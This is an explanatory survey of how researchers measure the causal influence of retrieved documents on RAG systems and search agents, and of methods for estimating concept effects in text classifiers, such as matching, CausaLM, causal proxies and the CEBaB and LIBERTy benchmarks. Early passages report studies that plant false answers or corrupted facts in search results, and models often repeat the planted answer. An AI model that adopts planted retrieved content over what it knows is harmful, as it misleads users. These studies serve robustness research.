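In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search engine finds passages related to a user's question, and software adds them to the prompt before the model answers. A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results, and decides after each search whether to answer or search again. Researchers can change the retrieved documents in several ways:

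| Change | Causal question |
|---|---|
| Remove a document | Would the output differ if the search had missed this document? |
| Insert a document or sentence | Would this information have changed the output if the search had found it? |
| Replace one document with another | Does it matter which of the two the model received? |
| Reorder the documents | Does a document's position matter when the content stays the same? |
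| Edit the answer inside a document | Does the output depend on this particular fact? |

Removal and editing can give very different results for the same document. If a model learned the answer in training, removing the document may have no effect, while editing it may still change the output. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer in web search results with a plausible wrong one. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, 14 models gave the planted answer an average of 56.4% of the time. Without searching, all 14 correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading the altered results. Sampling noise can't explain this, because a model that learned about Laika in training would hardly ever answer "Albert II" by chance.

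*From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares the effects of withholding and altering records in agents that use tools to carry out tasks. Withholding one decisive record made the agents 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act. Altering a record so that it ruled out the action made them 55 to 70 points less likely to act, though on a smaller set of cases.

### Masking the answer

Some RAG systems have one language model condense the retrieved passages before another, the *reader*, answers the question. In *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps because the condensed text contains the correct answer, which it did about 80% of the time. Their twelve runs covered four combinations of reader and dataset, each with 1,000 questions and three rewriting arrangements.

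They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap. If $P$ is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, and $R$ is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave, then

$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

For example, if the correct answer is "Linda Lingle" and the model answers "Governor Linda Lingle", then $P = 2/3$, $R = 1$ and F1 is 0.8, or 80 points.

Li and colleagues replaced every occurrence of the answer in the condensed text with "[MASK]" and ran the reader again. As a *placebo*, they masked a random non-answer span with the same number of words. Masking the answer lowered F1 by 37 to 65 points, while the placebo lowered it by at most 13 points and raised it slightly in five of the twelve runs.

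The placebo rules out the possibility that F1 fell only because the placeholder, or a gap of that length, disrupted the reader's predictions. But it masks only one random span, which is often unimportant, whereas the removal masks every occurrence of the answer. Masking a different name or date would be a stricter placebo.

The choice of placeholder also matters. In a separate test, Li and colleagues compared five placeholders using Qwen2.5-7B as the reader, on questions whose condensed text contained the answer. The table gives F1 for two of them:

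| Text given to the reader | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 23.9 | 17.5 |
| Condensed text | 54.4 | 62.2 |
| Condensed, random span masked | 50.6 | 60.2 |
| Condensed, answer replaced by "MASK" | 20.0 | 21.6 |
| Condensed, answer replaced by "thing" | 14.9 | 9.7 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, the condensed text still scores 4.1 points higher than the original passages when the placeholder is "MASK", but it scores 3.3 to 7.8 points lower with each of the other four placeholders. The gain with "MASK" is therefore not good evidence that rewriting has a benefit that doesn't depend on the answer.

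Li and colleagues inserted the answer for questions where neither the original nor the condensed text contained it. A note with the answer at the start of the text raised F1 by 0.7 to 9.7 points in ten of the twelve runs. Inserting the answer in the middle lowered F1 in nine of them. These effects are hard to interpret because many of the questions probably had yes/no answers, and a note that reads only "Note: yes." is a strange addition to a text. In the HotpotQA run with Qwen2.5-7B, 252 of the 363 questions whose condensed text lacked the answer were yes/no questions.

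### Why the masking result doesn't explain the gain from rewriting

The experiment shows that readers depend heavily on the answer being in the condensed text. Li and colleagues also attribute most of the gain from rewriting to the answer's presence, but their own results count against this. When GLM-4.7 was the reader, F1 was 73.7 with the original passages and 72.1 with the condensed text, so rewriting brought no gain. Yet masking the answer in the condensed texts lowered this reader's score by 49 to 65 points. Masking can therefore have a large effect even when rewriting brings no gain. Masking the answer in the original passages might lower the score by a similar amount, and comparing the two drops would be more informative.

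The main analysis also covers only questions where the answer appeared in both the original passages and the condensed text, so the answer's presence can't explain a difference in results between the two. The rewriter may instead make the answer easier to find, which is close to the usual explanation that rewriting improves the evidence.

Part of the gain may come from the scoring, because F1 penalizes extra words and a reader might answer more briefly when its context is brief. Rewriting raised Qwen2.5-7B's F1 on HotpotQA by 27 points in the main experiment, but by only 9 points in another that required answers of one to five words. The two experiments also used different rewriting prompts and samples, so the answer format may not account for the whole difference.

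### Deleting a document and replaying the search

A search agent may need a document that doesn't contain the answer. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, describe an agent that had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search returned a passage that named Linda Lingle as the sixth governor but didn't mention a party. The agent then searched for her name and found the party. They call passages like the one that named Lingle *bridge documents*.

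To find such documents, they ran an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. The agent could search up to four times and saw up to ten documents after each search. For each document it had read, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues returned to that point in the run, deleted the document, and let the agent continue. They compared the new run with the original on three measures:

- the fall in the F1 of the final answer, $\Delta_a$
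- the fall in the quality of the next query, $\Delta_q$, measured by how many supporting documents it found and how highly they ranked
- the number of extra turns the agent took, $\Delta_e$

They also measured each document's ordinary usefulness, defined as how much it improves the F1 of a model that sees only the question and that document. Over 23,322 observations, the rank correlation between ordinary usefulness and a combined score from the three replay measures was −0.026. In 35.7% of the observations, the document had no ordinary usefulness, but deleting it made the run worse as measured by the combined score.

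Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that the 35.7% share in the bridge category adds little evidence beyond the correlation. A single paragraph can rarely answer a question that requires two, so only 3.3% of the observations had positive ordinary usefulness. With so few useful documents, two unrelated scores would put 35.6% of the observations in the bridge category. When the researchers used search-engine relevance scores instead, which vary more, the correlation was still only −0.016. That test excluded the 59% of observations where two relevance scores didn't both rank the document high or both rank it low.

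### Direct effects and effects through later searches

Replaying the run measures a document's total effect, including its effect through the agent's later searches, which are mediators. Suppose the agent in the Hawaii example answers correctly 90% of the time. If we delete the first passage but keep the later search and its results, the agent might be right 80% of the time. If we delete the passage and let the agent search again, it might fail to find Lingle's name and be right only 30% of the time. The passage's direct effect is then 10 percentage points, and its total effect is 60.

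A document can score low on ordinary usefulness and still have a large total effect, because the score doesn't include the document's influence on later searches. The score doesn't measure the direct effect either, because it is computed without showing the model the other documents from the run. Measuring the direct effect would require deleting the document and keeping the rest of the run fixed.

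Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, warns that the fixed steps in this kind of comparison may be ones the agent would rarely have taken. In the Hawaii example, the agent would search for Linda Lingle without having read her name. Direct and indirect effects can also cancel out. For instance, a document might support approving a loan but also prompt a later check that raises a warning. A total effect of zero therefore doesn't prove that a document had no influence.

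*Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) gives a clearer example of retrieved text affecting later searches. The researchers replayed saved runs up to a point where the search tool had left out a web page's supporting passages. One continuation used the tool's original output, and the other replaced one passage in that output with a supporting passage from the same page. The replacement raised task success by 16.7 percentage points and reduced the number of further searches by 64%. Both continuations started from the same replayed point, so replaying can't explain the difference.

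### Chance and the combined score in *Bridge Evidence*

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran each deletion once and compared it with the original run. They set the temperature to zero and used identical hardware, but they don't report replaying the runs with nothing deleted. A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Mahale cites a test in which 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, because the load on the server affected the calculations. However, Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, found that a local model replayed exactly when it used a fixed seed and handled one request at a time.

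A *placebo replay* would measure this variation. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether replacing one of an agent's actions makes a failed run succeed. It replays the agent's original action five times from the same point and subtracts its success rate from that of the replacement. When 65 successful runs were checked this way, 24 failed in at least two of the five replays. These agents may have sampled more randomly than the one in *Bridge Evidence*, but the result shows how unstable the outcome of a single run can be.

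Even with perfect replay, deleting any document shortens the prompt and moves up the documents below it, which could be enough to change the agent's next query. Checking for this requires a placebo deletion, such as removing a document about an unrelated topic. Without one, we can't tell how many of the supposed bridge documents mattered because of their content.

Random variation in the scores pulls their correlation towards zero, and more observations wouldn't correct this. If only a tenth of the variation in each score were real, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.05. The near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of usefulness are unrelated.

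The combined score has a problem too. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 over its observed range, then added the three with equal weights:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\Delta_a + 1}{2} + \frac{\Delta_q + 1}{2} + \frac{\Delta_e + 2}{5}$$

A deletion that changes nothing scores $0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4$, and any higher score counts as evidence that the document helped. One extra turn adds 0.2, as much as a 40-point drop in the answer's F1. Suppose that deleting a misleading document turns a completely wrong answer into a correct one, but the agent takes three more turns. If the quality of the next query stays the same, the score is $0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5$, so the misleading document counts as helpful.

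On average, deleting a document raised the answer's F1 by about 2 points and added 0.13 turns. Many documents counted as helpful may therefore have saved a turn without improving the answer. Reporting each measure separately would show how often this happened.

### Names that reappear in the next query

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest that bridge documents work by giving the agent a name to search for. Names and other entities concentrated in the relevant documents appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for those found only in irrelevant documents.

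The question itself could confound this comparison, which doesn't involve deletion. "Hawaii" appears in the question about the governor, so it is likely to appear in both relevant documents and the next query, whatever the agent reads. The analysis doesn't appear to exclude such cases. Entities in bridge documents also reappeared less often than those in documents classed as useless (3.2% versus 4.5%), though this breakdown used a stricter cutoff for the combined score. A better test would change the name in a document and check whether the new name appears in the next query.

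### Tracing influence across turns

Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, try to trace influence back through a conversation without rerunning it. In one example, an airline's AI agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. This claim came from the agent's earlier conclusion that the customer was eligible, which it drew from the customer's health reason and a field in a booking record. The agent had found the record through a series of lookups that began with the customer's user ID. A standard attribution method, applied once to the claim, gave its highest score to a message that confirmed the cancellation but didn't mention insurance eligibility.

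Tokengeist applies an attribution method repeatedly:

1. Score all earlier turns by their contribution to the claim, and keep up to three.
2. If a turn came from the user or the system prompt, treat it as an original source and stop there.
3. If it came from a tool, go to the turn in which the agent called the tool.
4. If the agent wrote it, score the turns before it by their contribution to the whole message, and continue in the same way.

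The result is a graph of links between turns. Tang and colleagues tested Tokengeist on claims from simulated customer-service conversations and other tool-using dialogues. In the customer-service conversations, two attention-based methods found 18% of the original sources on average when applied once, and 87% when Tokengeist applied them repeatedly. Repetition also improved ContextCite, which estimates the effects of hiding parts of the context, raising its F1 for links between turns from 17 to 49. When applied only once, ContextCite measures direct effects, so it can miss the message where a claim originated.

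The results support following chains to find where information came from, but they are much weaker evidence about causal effects. Language models produced the reference graphs, people checked only some of them, and Tang and colleagues note that the graphs don't represent the model's internal causes. In the customer-service conversations, Tokengeist also found most of the original sources without measuring any influence on the model. A version that only compared the wording of different turns found 77% of them when applied repeatedly, up from 40% when applied once.

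Joining two real effects can also produce a false chain. Suppose an agent writes, "Your flight leaves at 9:40, and you can bring two bags," and later repeats the baggage allowance. Tokengeist traces the repeated allowance to this message, then traces the whole message, including the flight time, to its sources. It could therefore list the timetable as a source for the allowance, although changing the timetable would not change what the agent says about bags.

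### Planting an error and letting the agent continue

An experimenter can test a chain causally by changing the original source and rerunning everything after it. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) did this with search agents by changing a fact in the documents from one search. The agents still answered correctly in 71% of cases when the error was in the first search, 70% when it was in the second, and 27% when it was in the third. Later searches used an uncorrupted collection, so the agents could sometimes find the correct information again. Among cases with a later query, only 6% had the wrong fact in one. A chain that looks plausible in a transcript may therefore have little influence, because the agent can reach the same answer in other ways.

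Pothuru and colleagues also tested whether repairing one search at a time could locate the planted error in runs that failed. One method repaired a search and kept all later results fixed, while the other let the agent search again from that point. Both started with the first search and stopped as soon as a repair produced the correct answer:

| Location of the error | Later results kept fixed | Agent searches again |
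|---|---|---|
| First search (91 failed runs) | 88% located | 92% located |
| Second search (51 failed runs) | 59% located | 14% located |

Rerunning an agent from its first search can hide an error in the second, because the agent searches again and replaces the corrupted results with clean ones. The method then attributes the error to the first search. Shah describes a similar problem with random choices, where redrawing an irrelevant early step also redraws every step after it. Shah's solution is to choose the latest step at which a new draw still changes the outcome. In a simple simulation by Mahale, this rule always picked the tool call that carried out a decision, while reusing the original random noise for the later steps usually picked the retrieval that had led to the call. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because the outcome became fixed at the tool call but the retrieval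 made the difference.

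## Estimates from retrieved texts that differ in the concept

In experiments on search results, researchers sometimes replace one real document with another to avoid writing new text. They can measure the effect of a concept in the same way. Suppose a restaurant review praises the food and decor but complains about a rude waiter. To estimate how much the bad service lowers a model's rating, a researcher can search a collection for a similar review that describes good service, run the model on both and subtract one rating from the other.

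Statisticians call this *matching*. In medicine, it usually means comparing treated patients with untreated ones of similar age and health. Matching is an observational method even when the outcome comes from a language model. The researcher can run the model on both texts, but nobody assigned good or bad service to them at random, so the retrieved review may also differ in length, style or what it says about the food.

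### Choosing the number of matches

Let $x$ be a text in which the concept has the value $t$, and let $D(t')$ be the collection of candidate texts in which it has the value $t'$. An encoder $\phi$ turns each text into an embedding, and $s$ measures how similar two embeddings are, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. The best match is

$$m_1(x) = \arg\max_{x' \in D(t')} s(\phi(x), \phi(x')).$$

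The estimated individual effect is $f(m_1(x)) - f(x)$. Gat and colleagues also average over the $K$ most similar candidates:

$$\widehat{\text{ICaCE}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} f(m_i(x)) - f(x)$$

Suppose a model gives the review with the rude waiter a 0.55 probability of being positive, and would give the same review with a friendly waiter 0.85, so the true effect is 0.30. The six nearest candidates, in order of similarity, score 0.97, 0.78, 0.83, 0.86, 0.40 and 0.35. The last two score low because they also complain about the food. The estimate is 0.42 with $K=1$, 0.31 with $K=4$, and 0.15 with $K=6$.

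A single match has its own peculiarities, which tend to cancel out when several matches are averaged. But each additional match is less similar to the original, and if the later ones differ in a consistent direction, averaging can't remove the resulting error. If $K$ is large enough to include the whole collection, each estimate compares a review with the same average, and the mean of these estimates is the naive difference between the two groups.

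Gat and colleagues measured this with the error distance, the distance between the estimated effects and reference effects from human-edited restaurant reviews. For a small sentiment classifier, the error of their best matching method fell until about $K=20$ and then rose, returning to its $K=1$ level at $K=100$.

A lower error at a larger $K$ doesn't show that the matches are good. Across five classifiers, candidates picked at random had an average error of 0.66 with one match and 0.54 with ten. Gat and colleagues' best method had an error of 0.52 with one match, only slightly lower than that of ten random candidates.

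### What counts as similar

Gat and colleagues and Toker and colleagues compared several definitions of similarity. The errors in the two columns below aren't comparable with each other, because the texts, the models and $K$ all differ:

| Basis for choosing a match | Restaurant reviews, $K=1$ | Simulated texts, $K=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.66 | – |
| Propensity score | 0.70 | – |
| Equal predicted concept values | 0.58 | 0.45 |
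| Vectors of predicted concepts | – | 0.44 |
| General sentence embedding | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Embedding trained on the outcome | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Gat and colleagues' learned embedding | 0.52 | – |

The *propensity score* is the probability of treatment given everything else known about a case. In medicine, two patients with the same score were equally likely to get the drug. But Gat and colleagues computed the score from the full review, so the treatment groups' scores overlap little, and most should be close to 0 or 1. The candidates with the closest scores are those whose service is hard to classify, which may explain why this method did worse than random choice. Even a good propensity score only balances groups on average, so two texts with the same score can have little in common.

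Matching on *predicted concept values* uses small classifiers to label the food, noise and ambiance of each review, then picks a candidate with the same labels. This targets the confounders directly but ignores everything without a label, such as length and style. Toker and colleagues also tried comparing vectors of the classifiers' probabilities for all concepts. A review with a 55% chance of praising the food then counts as partly similar to one with a 95% chance, and the search always returns a candidate. This made little difference to the error.

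*General sentence embeddings* reflect overall similarity of meaning, whether or not it matters for the comparison. A review of excellent lobster may be closer to a review of terrible lobster than to one of excellent pizza, even though food quality is the confounder.

The two studies disagree about encoders trained to predict the outcome, such as a review's star rating. One reason to expect these encoders to fail is that the rating already reflects the service, so the encoder may match a review with superb food and a rude waiter to one with mediocre food and a friendly waiter. If both reviews earn three stars, the estimated effect of service is about zero. Gat and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Averaged over the five classifiers, the encoder's estimates were closer to the reference effects than random matches were in straight-line distance (0.75 compared with 0.89), but had a larger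 error in direction, measured by cosine distance (0.73 compared with 0.60). Estimates that are too small and point in arbitrary directions could produce this pattern.

In Toker and colleagues' tests, though, the outcome-trained encoder was the best of the five they tried. They suggest that it learns which features matter for the task, and so finds more meaningful neighbours. Its lead depended on the model under study. For DeBERTa, which has the same architecture as the encoder and learned the same task, the error was 0.16, compared with 0.34 for the next-best method. For GPT-4o, which had no training on the task, the errors were 0.48 and 0.52. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the encoder's resemblance to the model under study.

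### An embedding trained to ignore one concept

An ideal embedding for this purpose would ignore the treated concept and register differences in everything else. Gat and colleagues trained an encoder for each concept to approximate this. For every training review, they collected four sets of texts. For the review with excellent lobster and decor but a rude waiter, examples of each are:

1. **Counterfactuals:** ChatGPT makes the waiter friendly and leaves the lobster and decor excellent.
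2. **Matches:** Another customer's review praises the cosy atmosphere, the pizza and the service, so it agrees with the original on every concept except service.
3. **Misspecified counterfactuals:** ChatGPT changes the wrong concept, removing the praise for the decor and keeping the rude waiter.
4. **Misspecified matches:** Another review complains about high prices, noise and bland food, so its other concepts differ too.

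The encoder should rank these texts in this order by similarity to the original. Misspecified counterfactuals come third because they at least share the original's style and most of its content.

Training uses a *contrastive loss*, which is small when the original is closer to texts in a positive set $X_+$ than to texts in a negative set $X_-$. Writing $s(x, x')$ for the similarity of two texts' embeddings, the loss is

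$$\mathcal{L}(x, X_+, X_-) = -\log \frac{\sum_{x_+} e^{s(x, x_+)/\tau}}{\sum_{x_+} e^{s(x, x_+)/\tau} + \sum_{x_-} e^{s(x, x_-)/\tau}}.$$

The constant $\tau$, which Gat and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. With one text in each set, similarities of 0.9 to the positive text and 0.8 to the negative one give a loss of 0.31. Swapping the two similarities raises the loss to 1.31. The ranking requires six such comparisons, one for each pair of sets, with the higher-ranked set as the positive one. Comparing the first set with the third trains the encoder to give less weight to a change in the waiter than to a change in the decor.

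Training on texts written by ChatGPT reduced the error only slightly. Gat and colleagues trained another encoder using only the second and fourth sets, which contain real reviews. Its straight-line error was 0.66, compared with 0.65 for the full method. The two errors were also close when the candidates included human-written counterfactuals (0.15 and 0.13) or misspecified ones (0.72 and 0.70). An encoder trained on everything except the misspecified counterfactuals did worse when such texts were among the candidates. Its error was 0.83 because it ranked these near-copies above valid matches.

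The main advantage of matching over generating counterfactuals is speed, because no language model has to write text once the encoder is trained. Estimating effects for 100 reviews took 0.27 seconds with matching and 245 seconds with ChatGPT writing one counterfactual for each. The ChatGPT figure is the time for a single request multiplied by 100, so sending requests in parallel would narrow the gap. Using more matches takes almost no extra time, and the model under study has to process each candidate only once because its output can be stored and reused.

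### How a match can mislead

The matches must agree with the originals on every confounder. Suppose friendly service is more common in expensive restaurants, and a model adds 0.1 to its score for signs of an expensive restaurant. If 60% of the matches describe expensive restaurants but only 20% of the originals do, the estimated effect of friendly service is 0.04 too high. Using more matches won't correct this, because they come from the same mix of restaurants.

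A property unrelated to service is less of a problem. If long reviews get lower scores but are equally common with good and bad service, length doesn't bias the average effect in a large collection. Gat and colleagues point out that length can still distort the estimate when there are few candidates, since most of the long reviews may by chance describe good service, or most may describe bad. Length matters more for an individual effect, which by definition compares two versions of a text with the same style and length.

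Matching on variables that the concept affects is also a mistake. In Toker and colleagues' simulated CVs, gender affects education, and the reference is the total effect of gender, including its effect through education. But their methods based on concept values look for a CV of the other gender with the same education, so a perfect match estimates something closer to the direct effect. Matching only on confounders would avoid this but requires knowing the causal graph.

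Comparable texts must also exist. Toker and colleagues' interviews with nurses vary in gender, age, race, years of experience, licence, department and seniority, which gives 3,456 possible combinations, but the explanation methods had 500 texts. When no text matched on every other concept, they allowed one mismatch, but then the estimate includes the effect of that mismatch. Gat and colleagues' version of the method sometimes finds no match. Leaving out the unmatched texts changes what is being estimated, because the average then covers only texts with common combinations of concepts.

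Two of Gat and colleagues' tests show how much the error depends on the collection of candidate texts. When they added the human-written counterfactuals to the candidates, the error of their learned embedding fell from 0.52 to 0.09. The embedding could find the right text, but ordinary collections rarely contain it. In the other test, they estimated how a tweet writer's age, gender and job affect a classifier of political opinions. They allowed only matches on a different subject, so a tweet about abortion might have to match one about climate change. The learned embedding's error was 0.59, only slightly lower than the 0.66 for random matches.

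Finally, the concept labels must be correct, and matching can magnify the effect of a few errors. Suppose 2% of the reviews labelled as having friendly service actually describe rude waiters. These reviews are likely to resemble the original complaint, so the search may rank them near the top. If they make up four of the ten nearest matches, a true effect of 0.30 will appear as about 0.18. Reading the top matches would often reveal such errors. The labels don't have to come from people. Gat and colleagues' encoder did equally well when they trained it on labels from ChatGPT.

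### CausaLM and forgetting a concept

In 2020, language models were not yet good enough to rewrite texts reliably. Feder and colleagues considered realistic counterfactual texts too hard to generate in most cases, so in *CausaLM* they changed the model's representation of the text instead. They worked with BERT, an encoder that developers train on general text and then combine with a classifier for a specific task. CausaLM adds a round of training between these two stages, with the loss

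$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{control}} - \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{treated}}.$$

The first term keeps BERT good at its original tasks, such as filling in missing words. The second trains it to preserve *control concepts*, which might be confounders. The third uses a small classifier that predicts the treated concept from BERT's output. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its errors but, because of the minus sign, adjusts BERT to increase them. If this works, BERT's output contains little information about the concept. The parameter $\lambda$ controls the weight of this goal.

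To study adjectives, for example, Feder and colleagues masked words in product and film reviews and trained BERT so that a small classifier couldn't identify which masked words were adjectives. The control task was to identify the parts of speech of the other words. They compared a sentiment classifier built on the original BERT with one built on the altered version. The estimated effect is the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the test texts.

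CausaLM checked its method against edits whose effects could be computed. For adjectives, it deleted every adjective from each review. For gender and race, it built 33,738 sentences from 42 templates and swapped the names and pronouns, so that "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" became a sentence about Dan. It also varied how well the concepts predicted the correct label. The method could estimate the true effects, and classifiers built on the altered BERT could be less biased. A similar method without control concepts tended to overestimate effects, since it also removed information about related concepts. A fourth experiment, on the topics of reviews, had no true effects for comparison because a topic can't simply be deleted from a text.

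CausaLM doesn't need counterfactual texts, but it needs labels for the treated and control concepts, access to the encoder's weights, and new training for every concept. The need for weights rules out commercial models that return only text. CausaLM also measures the effect of removing information about a concept, which isn't the same as changing the concept's value. For example, removing information about service from the representation of a review doesn't show what the model would predict if the waiter had been friendly. And since the estimate adds up absolute differences, any change in the predictions caused by the extra training itself is counted as an effect of the concept.

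Toker and colleagues also tested LEACE, a newer method that directly calculates how to remove a concept's linear traces from a representation. They applied it only to medical posts, again because removing a concept differs from changing its value. A symptom can simply be absent, whereas removing gender from a CV has no such natural meaning.

### Causal proxy models

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained a second model to predict what the first would do with a counterfactual text. This *proxy* starts as a copy of the model under study and learns two tasks. Given an ordinary review, it should produce the same output as the original model. Given the review and a special token that means, for example, "service becomes positive", it should produce the original model's output for a version of the review with good service.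 If $q$ is the proxy, the estimated effect is

$$q(x, \text{service becomes positive}) - f(x).$$

A second variant gives the proxy the instruction by changing its internal activations. Wu and colleagues reserve part of one layer for each concept, 192 numbers per concept in BERT. To change the service to good, they replace the numbers reserved for service with those the proxy computes for any other review with good service. Training the proxy to give the right output after this replacement forces it to store its information about service in that part of the layer.

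Both variants need pairs of reviews only during training. Wu and colleagues tried 19,684 pairs that included human edits, and 74,574 pairs sampled from reviews with the same labels for every concept except one. The sampled pairs are matches, so a proxy trained on them has the same problems with unmeasured confounders and wrong labels. It also learns from many matches for similar reviews, so its prediction should be close to their average output, much like averaging over $K$ matches.

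They tested proxies for four small sentiment classifiers, and both variants beat the best earlier methods on the restaurant reviews. For BERT, the best earlier method had a straight-line error of 0.74. The variant with the special token reduced it to 0.63 with sampled pairs and 0.45 with human-edited pairs. The human-edited pairs may have done better partly because the test's reference effects also come from human edits, so the proxy could have learned the editors' habits.

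The proxies were also about as accurate as the original classifiers at predicting star ratings. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the original with the proxy, so that one model both makes the predictions and estimates the effects of concepts on them. A researcher who doesn't control the original model can't replace it, and has to collect outputs and train a new proxy for each model and each new version. With matching, the researcher can run the same pairs of texts through any model.

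## Tests against human-written and simulated counterfactuals

In the example of the rude waiter, the estimated effect of service ranged from 0.15 to 0.42, depending on the number of matches. We could tell which estimate was best only because the example stated the true effect, 0.30. In real studies the true effect is unknown, and comparing methods doesn't reveal it, because methods that agree may share the same error. To test a method, we need a *reference effect*, obtained in a way that we have better reason to trust than the method itself.

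As Wu and colleagues point out, nobody observes the review that the same diner would have written after the same meal if the waiter had been friendly. Researchers get around this by paying people to write the missing text, simulating the process that produces texts, or training a model to respond to its input in a chosen way. Some earlier experiments did this on a small scale, by adding typos to film reviews or asking a question about the patient's sex whose answer had to change. A benchmark provides a reference for every text.

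### Restaurant reviews edited by people

To build CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants. They tracked four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise), and a review could describe each one as good or bad, or not mention it. Crowdworkers edited the reviews to meet set goals, such as making the food sound bad, while trying to keep everything else the same. With the edits, the collection grew to 15,089 texts.

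Five other judgments then checked each text. Workers labelled all four concepts, and for 99% of the edits the majority label matched the goal. Workers also gave every text one to five stars, which shows how the same edits affected human readers. The table compares the average change in stars when a concept goes from bad to good with the change in the predictions of a BERT classifier:

| Concept | Human raters | BERT |
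|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The classifier learned the raters' response to food almost exactly, but it reacts to service about 45% more strongly than they do.

The edited text serves as the counterfactual in a review's individual concept effect (ICaCE). The labels can confirm that service changed while food, ambiance and noise stayed the same, but not that the diner would have written the edited text if the service had been different. A diner who liked the waiter might have written a warmer review from the first line, and an editor told to change only the service would leave out that warmth.

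Abraham and colleagues first used CEBaB to compare six published explanation methods, including TCAV and *CausaLM*, with matching on predicted concept values. Matching did better overall than all six, and only two did as well on any measure. This is partly because some of the methods, such as *CausaLM*, estimate only the effect of removing a concept.

### Texts simulated from known equations

Toker and colleagues published LIBERTy in January 2026. It replaces the human editor with a structural causal model in which every equation is known. In its CV dataset, the program draws each applicant's gender $G$ (0 for women, 1 for men), race $R$ (0 to 3) and age group $A$ (0 to 2) at random. Education $E$, from 0 for high school to 3 for a doctorate, and work experience $W$, from 0 to 2, then follow:

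$$E = \min(3, \max(0, \text{round}(0.4(R + A + G) + \varepsilon_E)))$$
$$W = \min(2, \max(0, \text{round}(0.5A + 0.3E + \varepsilon_W)))$$

Similar equations produce the applicant's socioeconomic status, volunteering and certificates. Statistical patterns in American labour data inspired the graph, but the coefficients do not estimate real-world effects.

GPT-4o turns the values into a CV. The prompt also includes a *persona*, made up of invented facts such as why the applicant chose the career, and a *template*, an outline based on a real personal statement. The model runs at a temperature of zero, so the same prompt should always give the same text, and without the persona and template, all applicants with the same values would have identical CVs.

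Counterfactuals follow Pearl's three-step procedure. For example, a Hispanic woman in the middle age group ($R=1$, $A=1$, $G=0$) with noise $\varepsilon_E = 0.4$ and $\varepsilon_W = 0.5$ has an education level of round(1.2) = 1, a bachelor's degree, and an experience level of round(1.3) = 1, or 6 to 10 years.

1. *Abduction* finds the noise behind the original. With ordinary texts a researcher would have to infer it, but here the program recorded it.
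2. *Action* sets the chosen concept to its new value, in this case $G = 1$.
3. *Prediction* recomputes everything downstream with the same noise. Education becomes round(1.6) = 2, a master's degree, and experience also becomes round(1.6) = 2, or 11 to 25 years. GPT-4o then writes a new CV from these values with the same persona and template.

If $\varepsilon_E$ had been 0.1, education would have rounded to 1 both times and only gender would have changed. The individual effects therefore differ between applicants, and they are total effects, which include effects through the mediators.

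The three datasets have texts of 310 to 350 words on average:

| Texts | What the model predicts | Causal structure | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with nurses | Workplace violence: none, verbal or physical | Gender, race and age affect the nurse's job, and all of them affect the risk | 1,317 |
| Medical forum posts | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | The disease causes the symptoms | 932 |
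| Personal statements for CVs | The applicant's quality, in three grades | Gender, race and age affect quality only through education and other mediators | 998 |

Even with the persona, template and decoding fixed, changing one concept can change other parts of the text. In a pair that Toker and colleagues print, the applicant's socioeconomic background changes from low to medium, but the new CV also adds leading teams and raising client engagement. A model that gives the new CV a better grade may be responding to the leadership experience. By the benchmark's definition, the change in grade is still the exact effect, because GPT-4o is part of the structural causal model. That effect includes both changing the concept and having GPT-4o write the CV again, so a different writer would give a different number. Accidental additions should average out over many CVs, unless the word "medium" tends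 to prompt GPT-4o to add achievements.

### Effects planted by training

A reference effect can also come from the model's training. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. They gave each attribute a random weight $w_i$ between −100 and 100, and each decision-maker picks the option with the higher weighted sum. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without including the weights in the training data.

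If the model has learned such a rule, the log-odds of choosing option $a$ over option $b$ should be roughly

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i (a_i - b_i),$$

up to a scaling factor. Each weight is then the effect of raising one attribute of option $a$ by one unit.

Training doesn't produce exactly the intended effects. Plunkett and colleagues had each model make 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. These learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. A method that recovered GPT-4o's learned weights perfectly would score only 0.84 against the intended weights, so the learned weights are the better reference.

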